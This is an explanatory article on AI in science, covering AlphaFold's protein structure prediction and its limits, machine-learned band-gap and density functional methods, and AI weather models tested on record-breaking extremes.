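The network also keeps a pairwise representation. For a chain of n amino acids this is an n × n grid, and each cell holds 128 numbers about how two of the amino acids relate to each other, including roughly how far apart they are. A chain of 300 has 90,000 cells. The network revises the table and the grid together in 48 rounds, using correlations in the table to update the grid and the grid to decide which parts of the table matter most. It also combines cells in threes, because distances have to be consistent. If d(i, j) is the distance between amino acids i and j, then for any third amino acid k:

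d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j)

The developers arranged the calculation so that the network could easily learn this inequality, rather than programming it in as a rule. This gave the network a useful inductive bias, a tendency to learn one kind of rule when several fit the data.

The structure module then turns the grid into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module shifts and rotates each one over eight rounds. It also sets the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. The system feeds the result back through the whole network three times to refine it.

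Finally, the network learned during training to predict how well its placement of each amino acid would match the real structure, on a scale from 0 to 100. A score above 90 indicates a very reliable placement, while a score below 50 often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape.

AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights, and its developers trained it on the archive's roughly 170,000 structures. They also used an early version to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, and added the high-confidence predictions to the training data.

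### Accuracy in 2020 and since

Through the 2010s, the winner of CASP's hardest category, for proteins with few known relatives of similar shape, typically scored between 30 and 50. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Across all categories, its median error in placing the backbone of the chain was 0.96 Å, leaving out the worst-placed 5% of each protein, according to figures Nielsen quotes from the *Nature* paper. The next-best group's error was 2.8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. On a different measure, *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* puts AlphaFold 2's typical error at about 1.5 Å. Either way, its lead over rival experts was far larger than WeatherNext's.

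AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures better than every expert, but measuring them in the laboratory was still generally more reliable. Biologists told Nielsen that nobody would accept a prediction as true on its own, although it could save months of work. But in a 2022 study of 904 human proteins, AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), one of the standard laboratory methods.

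CASP (2026) describes a second jump in 2022, for complexes of several proteins, and signs of a plateau in 2024. For single proteins there was little left to gain. In *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues call predicting the fold of a single domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit, "nearly solved". For every target in 2024, at least one competitor got the fold right. The remaining errors were in details, such as irregular stretches and changes of shape that occur when chains meet.

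The results of CASP17 came out at the end of November 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their candidate structures. Immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, were a major area of failure in earlier rounds. Coming first in that category shows that the team beat its rivals, but all the teams may still have done badly.

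### Four conditions for success

Protein structure prediction had four features that let a narrow system succeed without general scientific ability. Researchers had a large public archive of solved structures. The input was always an amino acid sequence, and the output was always a set of atomic positions. A computer could score any prediction automatically, which training requires. Evolution had left patterns in the data that reveal which amino acids touch.

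Experiments with OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, indicate roughly how large the archive had to be. Its developers retrained it on random samples of the structures. With 10,000 structures it did about as well as with the full archive, and with only 1,000 it slightly outperformed the first AlphaFold, which had won CASP in 2018. They also removed 95% of the broad classes of protein shape from the training data, and the retrained network still performed about as well as the first AlphaFold. That is hard to explain if the system only memorises shapes. But these networks still had access to the sequence databases, so a small archive may be enough only when evolutionary data supply a great deal of additional information.

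The table applies the conditions to two other tasks, predicting RNA structure and choosing a drug target. RNA is a chemical relative of DNA that, like proteins, folds into shapes. A drug target is the protein a drug should act on to treat a disease.

| Condition | Protein structure | RNA structure | Choosing a drug target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large archive of solved cases | Yes | Much smaller | Few cases in which a drug has confirmed the choice |
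| Fixed input and output | Yes | Yes | No; evidence can come from genetics, patients or animals, and the best answer may not be a single protein |
| Automatic score | Yes | Yes | No; the test is a clinical trial lasting years |
| Regularities left by evolution | Strong | Weaker | Nothing comparable |

Drug-target choice meets none of the conditions in the table, and no specialist system like AlphaFold has come close to taking it over. Predicting RNA structure is a more informative test because it meets some of them. Developers had claimed that deep learning had solved structure prediction for RNA and DNA too. In CASP's 2024 assessment, their methods were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly when no related structure was available. So the archive of known structures and the evolutionary record seem to matter even when the task is well defined. This could change soon, because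 new methods for RNA are appearing quickly.

The fourth condition is too specific because it requires evolution, and AI also succeeded at forecasting hurricanes, which don't evolve. Both tasks have a regularity that shows up in the available data. We can infer a lot about a storm's path from its surroundings, and a lot about a protein's contacts from related sequences.

People had met most of the conditions for AlphaFold's success before it existed. Biologists had spent half a century filling the archive of protein structures, and the founders of CASP had settled what counted as a good prediction. People had therefore done much of the work that takes general scientific ability before the network began training.

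### Can a general-purpose model do without the conditions?

The checklist might apply only to narrow systems. When an audience member asked Nielsen about fields without clean data, he said that he used to think AI would struggle there but had changed his mind. A model trained on many kinds of data may apply what it learned from one kind to another, as language models seem to write better code because they were also trained on ordinary text.

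Protein folding now provides a test. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) gave 12 general-purpose coding agents the sequences from CASP16 and barred them from using other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on proteins with a close match in the archive, but averaged less than half its score on proteins for which a search found no match.

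Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have underestimated these agents. A score of 57 is remarkable for a model not built to fold proteins, but most of it depended on the archive and the evolutionary record, which AlphaFold also needed. Ouyang is more sceptical in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*.

The models may also have had more specialised training than their name suggests. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when Tu shuffled the sequence. It did better on larger protein families, as one would expect if it had learned from sequence databases. Models from OpenAI and Google showed almost no such ability. Some of what looks like general intelligence applied to proteins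 therefore probably comes from training on proteins.

### Is the general problem still unsolved?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, forecast in 2008 that AI would solve protein folding. He has argued that this was predictable because evolution repeatedly found sequences that fold reliably, so the physics must be well behaved enough for a learning system to pick up the pattern.

An objection from complexity theory is that evolution's success is weak evidence of how hard folding is in general. In one standard abstract model, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, the chain lies on a grid, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-repelling amino acids. Finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard, so a program that could solve every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no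 such program exists.

Evolved proteins are a tiny and unusually regular part of all possible sequences. They reuse a few thousand basic folds, and natural selection has removed most chains that fold unreliably. AlphaFold's weights and the sequence databases store a great deal of information about these proteins. Complexity theorists call such information "advice". It can take any amount of work to prepare, but it then lets a fast program solve cases it otherwise couldn't. On this view, evolution and the people who built the archive did the hard part beforehand, nobody has solved the general problem, and a system specialised for evolved proteins is bound to fail on other sequences.

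The account of why AlphaFold works is convincing and fits the checklist, but the conclusion that it must fail on sequences that never evolved goes too far. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, any fast program must get some sequences wrong, but it could be right about a great many that never evolved. Protein designers routinely use AlphaFold to check invented sequences, and many of the resulting proteins do take the predicted shape. This is an easy test, because designers favour stable, simple shapes, and Nielsen describes the results for mutated and artificial proteins as a mixture of successes and failures.

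The hardest cases may not matter to biology. NP-hardness limits real protein chains as well as computers. If a chain's lowest-energy shape is extremely difficult to find, the chain will probably get stuck in various other shapes, leaving no single structure to predict. The general problem in the abstract model is unsolved, but biologists wanted the shapes of proteins that do fold, and they now have them for most single proteins. Still, the complexity argument is a good reason not to infer from AlphaFold that AI could predict any molecular system equally well.

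### What a predicted structure leaves out

AlphaFold does not show how a protein folds. The pieces in its structure module move independently and can pass through one another, so its rounds of adjustment do not reproduce the physical folding process. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) notes that tools like AlphaFold also can't simulate how proteins change over time or model them in their natural setting inside a cell. Many proteins work by switching between shapes, and CASP now has a separate category for predicting the full set of shapes a protein takes.

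Designing a protein to do a particular job is the reverse of structure prediction and needs other tools, which general-purpose models have recently become good at using. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes two Claude models using specialised design and prediction programs to design proteins that bind to 15 targets. They succeeded against 14, and between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports laboratory evidence of binding to five targets by proteins that the models designed through reasoning and code.

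In Anthropic's experiment, a general-purpose model chose what to try and had structure predictors among its tools. John Jumper, who led the development of AlphaFold, has made a similar distinction. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) quotes him contrasting machines that can read science and reason about it a little with superhuman structure predictors, and asking how to make the two work together.

Predictions are also less reliable for proteins unlike those in the databases. CASP's list of weak areas includes proteins from viruses and parasites, which often have few known relatives, and recently evolved surfaces between proteins. Antibodies are difficult for a similar reason. The body develops them against a new target within weeks, so the two have no long history of changing together. CASP has found the confidence estimates consistently reliable, so a biologist can often use them to tell which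 parts of a prediction to ignore.

### Altering the binding site

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including potential drugs. It replaces the structure module with a network that starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. A drug binds because its shape and charges suit a pocket in the protein, so researchers can test whether the system has learned this by altering the pocket.

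Masters, Mahmoud and Lill published such a test in 2025. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed the amino acids that hold ATP in place. In one version they replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so most of the attraction to ATP should disappear. In another they used phenylalanine instead, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems mostly still placed ATP in the original site, in some cases with atoms overlapping.

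The systems had probably learned that enzymes of this family hold ATP in that spot, and the altered sequences still resembled the family. The systems do have to put the molecule somewhere, since they cannot report that it doesn't bind. Changes this drastic are also rare in nature and might stop the real protein from folding. Even so, a system that had learned the forces involved should not leave atoms overlapping.

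CASP's results suggest that the weakness matters in practice. In 2024 deep learning methods often fell short of experimental accuracy for proteins bound to small molecules, especially when they had few similar examples to learn from. Drug developers are often most interested in those cases.

### How far research moved

In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, and the database later grew to more than 200 million. Because the release was sudden, economists can use it to measure how automating one subtask affects a science. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with research on proteins that already had one, for which the release made less difference.

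They found that biologists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate. The predictions mostly helped with those experiments, for instance by supplying the first guess that crystallographers need to interpret their X-ray data. Basic research on proteins without a previous structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* describes a laboratory studying zebrafish reproduction that had identified a key protein but lacked the expertise to determine its structure. AlphaFold's prediction helped the scientists plan experiments on what the protein did, and they eventually published the work in the leading journal *Cell*.

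The 15% to 40% is a relative figure, so it would rise if some researchers moved from well-known proteins to neglected ones, even without any increase in the total amount of research. Hill and Stein describe a shift in research towards less-studied proteins.

This effect is small compared with the improvement in prediction, but it is about what you would expect from speeding up a single step. If finding a structure took a fifth of a project's time, making it instantaneous would let a laboratory finish at most 25% more projects. The other work, such as choosing the protein and running the experiments, would take as long as before. Some projects gain much more because they could not have gone ahead without a structure.

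Hill and Stein found no sign that early-stage drug development had so far turned to the newly covered proteins. Drug development is slow, so an effect may still appear. But a company also needs to know that acting on a protein would help patients, and a predicted structure can't show that.

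## Estimating how far above humans a system can go: electrons in materials

Structure predictors have little room to improve on single proteins, but on other tasks a machine could beat the experts and still be far from the best possible answer. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Three things limit headroom: the amount of computation an accurate answer takes, the accuracy of the training data, and missing facts about the particular object.

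Materials scientists run into all three when they predict band gaps. The band gap of a semiconductor or an insulator is the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, between the levels they normally fill and the empty levels above. Its width determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV) and diamond's is about 5.5 eV. The task is to predict the width from a crystal's chemical composition and the arrangement of its atoms.

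### What an exact answer costs

The Schrödinger equation is too hard to solve exactly for a real material because electrons repel one another. Its solution, called the wavefunction, therefore needs a value for every combination of positions that the electrons could occupy. With N electrons and a grid of K points in each direction, each electron has K³ possible positions, and the number of values is

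(K³)ᴺ = K³ᴺ

The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even on a very coarse grid of 10 points in each direction, its wavefunction has 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of electrons at each point instead. On the same grid, the density is a list of 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. A part of the theory called the exchange-correlation functional accounts for the electrons' more complicated effects on one another. Its exact form is unknown, but with it DFT would give exact energies. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud and underestimates band gaps by about half. A more accurate method called GW calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron,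 allowing for how the other electrons respond.

titotal, who works in computational physics, uses these two methods to show how quickly accuracy becomes unaffordable. The cost of LDA grows as N³ and the cost of GW as N⁴. Suppose that an LDA calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute on a 128-core computer, and that the methods differ only in the exponent.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
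| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 16 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

In practice the difference is larger for small crystals. In *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) estimate that GW takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing time as an ordinary DFT calculation, based on timings for a crystal with two atoms in its repeating unit.

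The extra computation does improve accuracy. In *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) spent several million processor hours testing versions of GW against measured band gaps. They had to limit the more demanding versions to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. On the 94 materials for which every method gave an answer, the average error was 0.82 eV for HSE06, a popular and fairly demanding form of DFT, 0.58 eV for a form of DFT fitted to measured band gaps, and 0.30 eV for the most advanced version of GW. Another version of GW, which needed much less computation, had an average error of 0.31 eV, so the last increase in computation barely improved average accuracy.

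titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1%, and answers that no current method can do it in any practical amount of time. In the older GW results that titotal cites, even diamond was off by 8%. The best calculation by Großmann and colleagues gives diamond 5.64 eV, less than 3% too high, but this is partly luck. The calculation ignores the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the real gap by about 0.4 eV, and another of its approximations happens to lower the calculated gap by nearly as much.

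The table is good evidence about the computing time that known methods need, but it doesn't show how hard the problem itself is, and it tells us little about methods nobody has discovered yet. titotal is right that there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone, including a very intelligent AI, can reach in a given time. But N⁴ is how the computing time of GW scales, and nobody has proved that predicting a band gap has to take that long. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without simulating how they fold, and a similar shortcut may exist for the electrons in materials that people care about.

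### Which block of silicon?

Even an exact solution would describe an ideal crystal. As titotal points out, the precise band gap of a real block of silicon depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, and on whether its atoms form a regular crystal at all. Someone has to measure these facts, because no amount of computation can supply them.

Carvalho and colleagues compiled published band gap measurements for 752 materials, 249 of which had more than one. For those 249, the lowest and highest values typically differed by 0.20 eV. Some of this variation comes from differences between samples and some from the measurements, so even a perfect calculation for the ideal crystal would appear to have errors when compared with these measurements.

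Other published values are wrong for this purpose. The list of measurements that Großmann and colleagues used gave beryllium selenide a gap of 5.5 eV, while their best calculation gave 3.98 eV. The listed value came from measuring how the material absorbs light, which can miss the smallest gap if an electron also has to change its momentum to cross it. A later X-ray experiment found 3.8 eV. For barium oxide, the list had 4.8 eV, from a sample with a contaminated surface. Two older experiments had found about 4.1 eV, close to the calculated 4.07 eV. A system that predicted both gaps correctly would have scored worse against the original list than one that reproduced the mistakes.

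### Learning from calculations that are wrong

Most machine learning in titotal's field trains networks to reproduce DFT results, and titotal argues that this can only yield faster copies of DFT. The reason is that DFT's errors are mostly systematic. For a material x, the calculated value is

y(x) = true value + b(x)

where b(x) is the error that the approximation makes for that material. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel over many training examples. But b(x) follows rules, just as the true value does, and a network trained to predict y learns both.

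*Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate* (2026) has an unusually clean test of this. An interatomic potential is a program that takes the positions of atoms and returns their energy and the forces on them, without calculating what the electrons do. The paper compares several physics-based methods with potentials trained on them, using a reaction's energy barrier, which is the energy the molecules need to react. The best estimate of the barrier is 9.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol; one electronvolt is about 23 kcal/mol). The crudest method gave 17.58, and the potential trained on it gave 17.56. The most accurate single method gave 9.79, and its potential gave 9.78.

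Small errors in a reaction's energy barrier matter because the reaction rate depends exponentially on the barrier. One method overestimated the barrier by only 0.42 kcal/mol, and its predicted rate at room temperature was 45% of the correct value. The potential trained on data from that method also predicted 45% of the correct rate.

But chemists can get past the limit by combining calculations of different quality to estimate what a better calculation would give, which removes much of the systematic error. In the test, potentials based on two such schemes predicted barriers of 9.54 and 9.61, closer to the best estimate than any single method in the comparison. titotal's limit therefore applies to networks that learn only from uncorrected DFT results. titotal also mentions attempts to find a better exchange-correlation functional as a possible exception.

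### Large interatomic models

Universal interatomic models, such as Microsoft's MatterSim and Meta's UMA, are potentials that cover much of the periodic table. Their developers trained them mainly on DFT calculations. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Atomistic Learning* (2025) explains that potentials trained this way inherit the accuracy of DFT but need much less computation. In most of them, an atom's energy depends only on its surroundings, so simulating 100 times as many atoms takes about 100 times as long, compared with about a million times as long for DFT. This speed makes some simulations possible that nobody could otherwise run, but the models don't improve on DFT's accuracy. Because they leave out the electrons, they also do not predict band gaps unless someone trains them on that task separately.

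A high score on a benchmark may show only that a model reproduces density functional theory (DFT). *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) tests machine-learning potentials on materials under pressure against DFT calculations, so a perfect score would mean a perfect copy of DFT. The models can also be worse than DFT outside their training distribution. Early ones underestimated how strongly atoms resist being pushed out of place, because their training data consisted mostly of atoms near their resting positions.

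Better data make potentials more accurate. *Reactive Chemistry at Unrestricted Coupled Cluster Level* (2025) reports energies and forces for 3,119 arrangements of organic molecules, calculated with coupled cluster theory, which is much more accurate than DFT but takes much more computation. A potential trained on these data predicted reaction barriers over 0.1 eV more accurately than one trained on DFT data. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV in a barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50. The improvement was shown only for reactions between organic molecules in a gas.

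Coupled cluster calculations take too much computing time to repeat for millions of materials. One solution is to train a network on the difference between the DFT and coupled cluster energies, which is usually easier to learn than the total energy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Atomistic Learning* reports that fewer than 200 coupled cluster calculations were enough in some cases, for repeating structures of up to 100 atoms.

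### Skala, a learned density functional

Microsoft's Skala is a neural network that replaces the exchange-correlation functional in a DFT program, which still solves its usual equations. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained it on energy differences from methods that approximate the wavefunction directly. These methods are accurate to about 1 kcal/mol but too slow for large molecules. The current version, Skala-1.1, was trained on about 400,000 energy differences. According to Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*, that is 2.5 times as many as the first public version had.

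The usual test for such functionals is GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems. Skala-1.1 has a weighted average error of 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best rival in the comparison and 6.38 for B3LYP, which chemists have used for decades. Luise and colleagues removed from the training data every molecule of more than two atoms that matched one in the test. They left some newer functionals out of the comparison, including one with a reported error of 2.47, partly because those functionals were trained on some of the test problems.

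Both of those rivals are hybrid functionals, which require a slow extra calculation. The hybrids that Luise and colleagues timed took three to six times as long to evaluate as Skala, although the timings exclude the rest of the DFT calculation. For these molecules, Skala is more accurate than the best hybrid and faster to evaluate than hybrids generally. The 13% gain in accuracy is useful but not dramatic. Skala is faster than the methods that produced its training data, but not more accurate.

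Skala's training data contained no solids and almost nothing on transition metals such as iron. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) tested the unchanged network on crystals. Its average band-gap error on 15 materials was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA, a simple functional, and 0.44 eV for HSE, a hybrid that materials scientists often use but that needs more computation. The gap between Skala and HSE is so small that replacing one disputed measurement, for boron arsenide, reverses their order.

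In the same tests, Pototschnig and colleagues also used Skala to calculate the spacing of the atoms in ten solids, and all ten results were too small. The band-gap test avoided this error by using measured spacings, which aren't available for a material that nobody has made yet. Skala's accuracy on molecules therefore carried over to some properties of solids but not others, and researchers needed separate tests to find out which.

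### Learning from measurements

To get around the limit another way, Carvalho and colleagues trained a network to predict the difference between a DFT band gap and the measured one, then added this correction to the DFT result. They trained on 80% of their 752 materials, tested on the rest, and repeated this with five random splits. For PBE, a standard functional that takes relatively little computation, the correction cut the average error by 49%, to 0.47 eV.

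They also compared the corrected gaps with GW on 132 materials. The average error was 1.13 eV for PBE alone, 0.41 eV for corrected PBE, and 0.28 eV for GW, which takes at least 1,000 times as much computation. But more than a quarter of these materials were in the training data each time. On the others, corrected PBE's average error was 0.48 eV. The correction makes PBE far more accurate with almost no extra computation, and corrected PBE is a fast but less accurate substitute for GW.

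That accuracy is still too low for some practical decisions. Solar cells work best with a band gap of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 eV, but of 73 materials with measured gaps in that range, the corrected calculation placed only 31 inside it. The network performed worse when trained on almost five times as many materials but with less reliable measurements. The network is also unreliable for materials with very wide gaps, such as magnesium oxide.

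### Estimating the headroom

Before calling a result dramatic, find the error of the best experts with their best tools, eₓ, and estimate the error that a perfect system would appear to have on the same test, e₀. If a new system's error is eₛ, the share of the headroom that it has used is

(eₓ − eₛ) / (eₓ − e₀)

For band gaps of small crystals, eₓ is about 0.3 eV, the error of the best GW calculations. The scatter between published measurements suggests that e₀ is around 0.1 eV, though mistakes like the one for beryllium selenide could make it higher. A hypothetical system with an error of 0.2 eV would have used half the headroom. Its developers could also truthfully say that it cut PBE's error by more than 80%, which sounds more impressive. The corrected PBE gaps are a large advance in speed, but their errors of 0.41 to 0.48 eV are still above eₓ, so they have used none of the headroom in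 accuracy.

The estimate depends on which materials the test includes. GW takes far too much computation for routine use on a crystal with 10,000 electrons in its repeating unit, so experts usually rely on some form of DFT for such crystals, with typical errors of 0.5 eV or more. A system accurate to 0.3 eV would only match the experts on small crystals but would clearly beat their usual method on large ones.

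Better measurements on purer samples would lower e₀ and create more headroom. Until then, a reported error of 0.03 eV on the existing data would be suspicious. Measurements of the same material often differ by much more than that, so the most likely explanation would be that test answers had leaked into the training data.

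## Testing a system outside its training data: record-breaking weather

A learned emulator can have a good average score and still make large errors on rare cases, and record-breaking weather is a natural test for such errors. If a network's training data begin in 1979 and a town has its hottest July day since then, its training data contain no July temperature that high for that town. A physics-based model solves the same equations on that day as on any other.

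### Three AI models against one physics-based model

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They identified records using ERA5, the ECMWF reconstruction of past weather on which most AI weather models train. For each of about 244,000 grid cells on land, they found the highest temperature for each calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Any higher value in a test year counted as a heat record, and they defined cold and wind records in the same way. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records came from far fewer weather events, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

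The baseline was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

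Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. Zhang calls it an "implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), a co-author says that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

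Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken can reward a forecaster who predicts a record every day, because the false alarms are never counted. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues discuss it and also ran tests that count false alarms, and HRES performed best in those too.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether gaps in the training data caused the errors, which a comparison of finished models cannot show. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. From its training set they removed every snapshot in which the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, so this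 removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same number of snapshots at random from those without strong cyclones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

The control version forecast these storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, storms intensified until they neared the 988 hPa limit and then almost stopped strengthening, with pressures barely falling below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already past the limit, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Its output gave no sign that the forecast was unreliable, and it scored as well as the control on global weather and weaker cyclones.

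The reduced training set still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, but they didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing moisture. The relationship between pressure and wind also differs between the two. Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean harmed the forecasts much less. A network trained without strong Atlantic storms could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar ones in the Pacific.

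### Averages and single runs

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that Zhang and colleagues had compared two different kinds of forecast. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast. GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi are trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median. Both methods pull forecasts away from extremes, whereas HRES computes one physically possible outcome.

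Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 37, 39, 41 or 43°C, and that the record is 40.5°C. A model trained on squared error should forecast the average, 40°C, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%. A single run of a physical model would exceed the record half the time. The averaging model therefore appears to have a ceiling even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly.

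The errors grow for a similar reason. On days when the record falls, the forecast of 40°C is too low by 2°C on average, and on the 43°C days alone it is too low by 3°C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Beyond the record* that selecting more extreme outcomes makes even a perfect forecast of the average look worse.

But averaging can't explain everything that Zhang and colleagues found. Their main measure of error was the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. In the example, on days when the record is broken, this error is 2.2°C for the averaged forecast and 3.2°C for a single run drawn at random from the four possibilities. So although averaging makes forecasts too mild, by itself it should have given the AI models a smaller error than HRES on record days. HRES had the smaller error, so either it had better information about those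 days or something else in the comparison favoured it.

### Scoring a whole ensemble

Comparing an AI ensemble with a physics-based ensemble avoids the mismatch, because both give a range of possible outcomes. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble it is

CRPS = (average distance between a member and the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two members)

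Lower scores are better. Suppose the members of an ensemble forecast 37, 39, 41 and 43°C, and the temperature reaches 43°C. The members miss by 6, 4, 2 and 0, which averages 3. The average distance between two members is 3.33, and half of that is 1.67, so the score is 3 − 1.67 = 1.33. A single forecast of 40°C has no spread, so its score is its error, 3. WeatherNext's training score is the version of this formula for two forecasts.

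A simpler measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a record fell and 0 if not. Half the members in the example are above 40.5°C, so the ensemble gives a record a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.25 whether or not one occurs. The single forecast of 40°C gives a record a probability of 0, so it scores 1 if a record falls and 0 if not. Averaging the score over all days counts false alarms as well as missed records, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

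Wessel and colleagues used these scores to compare ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, on temperatures over land in 2022. The better AI system was WeatherNext 2, Google DeepMind's general weather model, which produces its ensemble in the same way as the cyclone system. At 72 hours ahead, its CRPS was 25% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and its Brier score for heat records was 24% lower. In forecasts made 12 hours to five days ahead, 9–17% of records were hotter than every member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble, compared with 39–45% for the physics-based ensemble. London's record heat on 19 July 2022 was hotter than every physics-based member even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one that occurred.

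The large difference in missed records arises mostly because the physics-based ensemble has too little spread, a known fault that can be corrected. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the share of missed records fell to 9–16%. The corrected ensemble then predicted records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected one's. WeatherNext 2 therefore still led, but by less than the difference in missed records suggests.

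WeatherNext 2 also scored better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Its Brier score for records was 10% better at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some misses are unavoidable because a forecast for a grid cell tens of kilometres wide cannot capture every local peak.

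The study has a weakness as a test of extrapolation. It defines records as temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have been no hotter than days in the model's training data.

### Wind, deeper records and the choice of reference

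Van Velthoven and colleagues fixed this by using a version of the CRPS that counts only differences beyond the 1979–2021 extremes. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The table shows how much each AI ensemble improved on the physics-based one, measured against ERA5. Negative numbers mean the AI ensemble did worse.

| Records in 2022 | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
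|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four AI systems | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold, all four AI systems | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
| Wind, three AI systems | 16% to 19% | Still ahead, by less |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29% | Still behind |

GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast, so its failure on wind may not apply to the full model. But WeatherNext 2 was also about 5% behind in ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the record. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found a similar weakness in tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for the storm's location than the physics-based ensemble did. But it underestimated peak winds, which the physics-based ensemble forecast more accurately.

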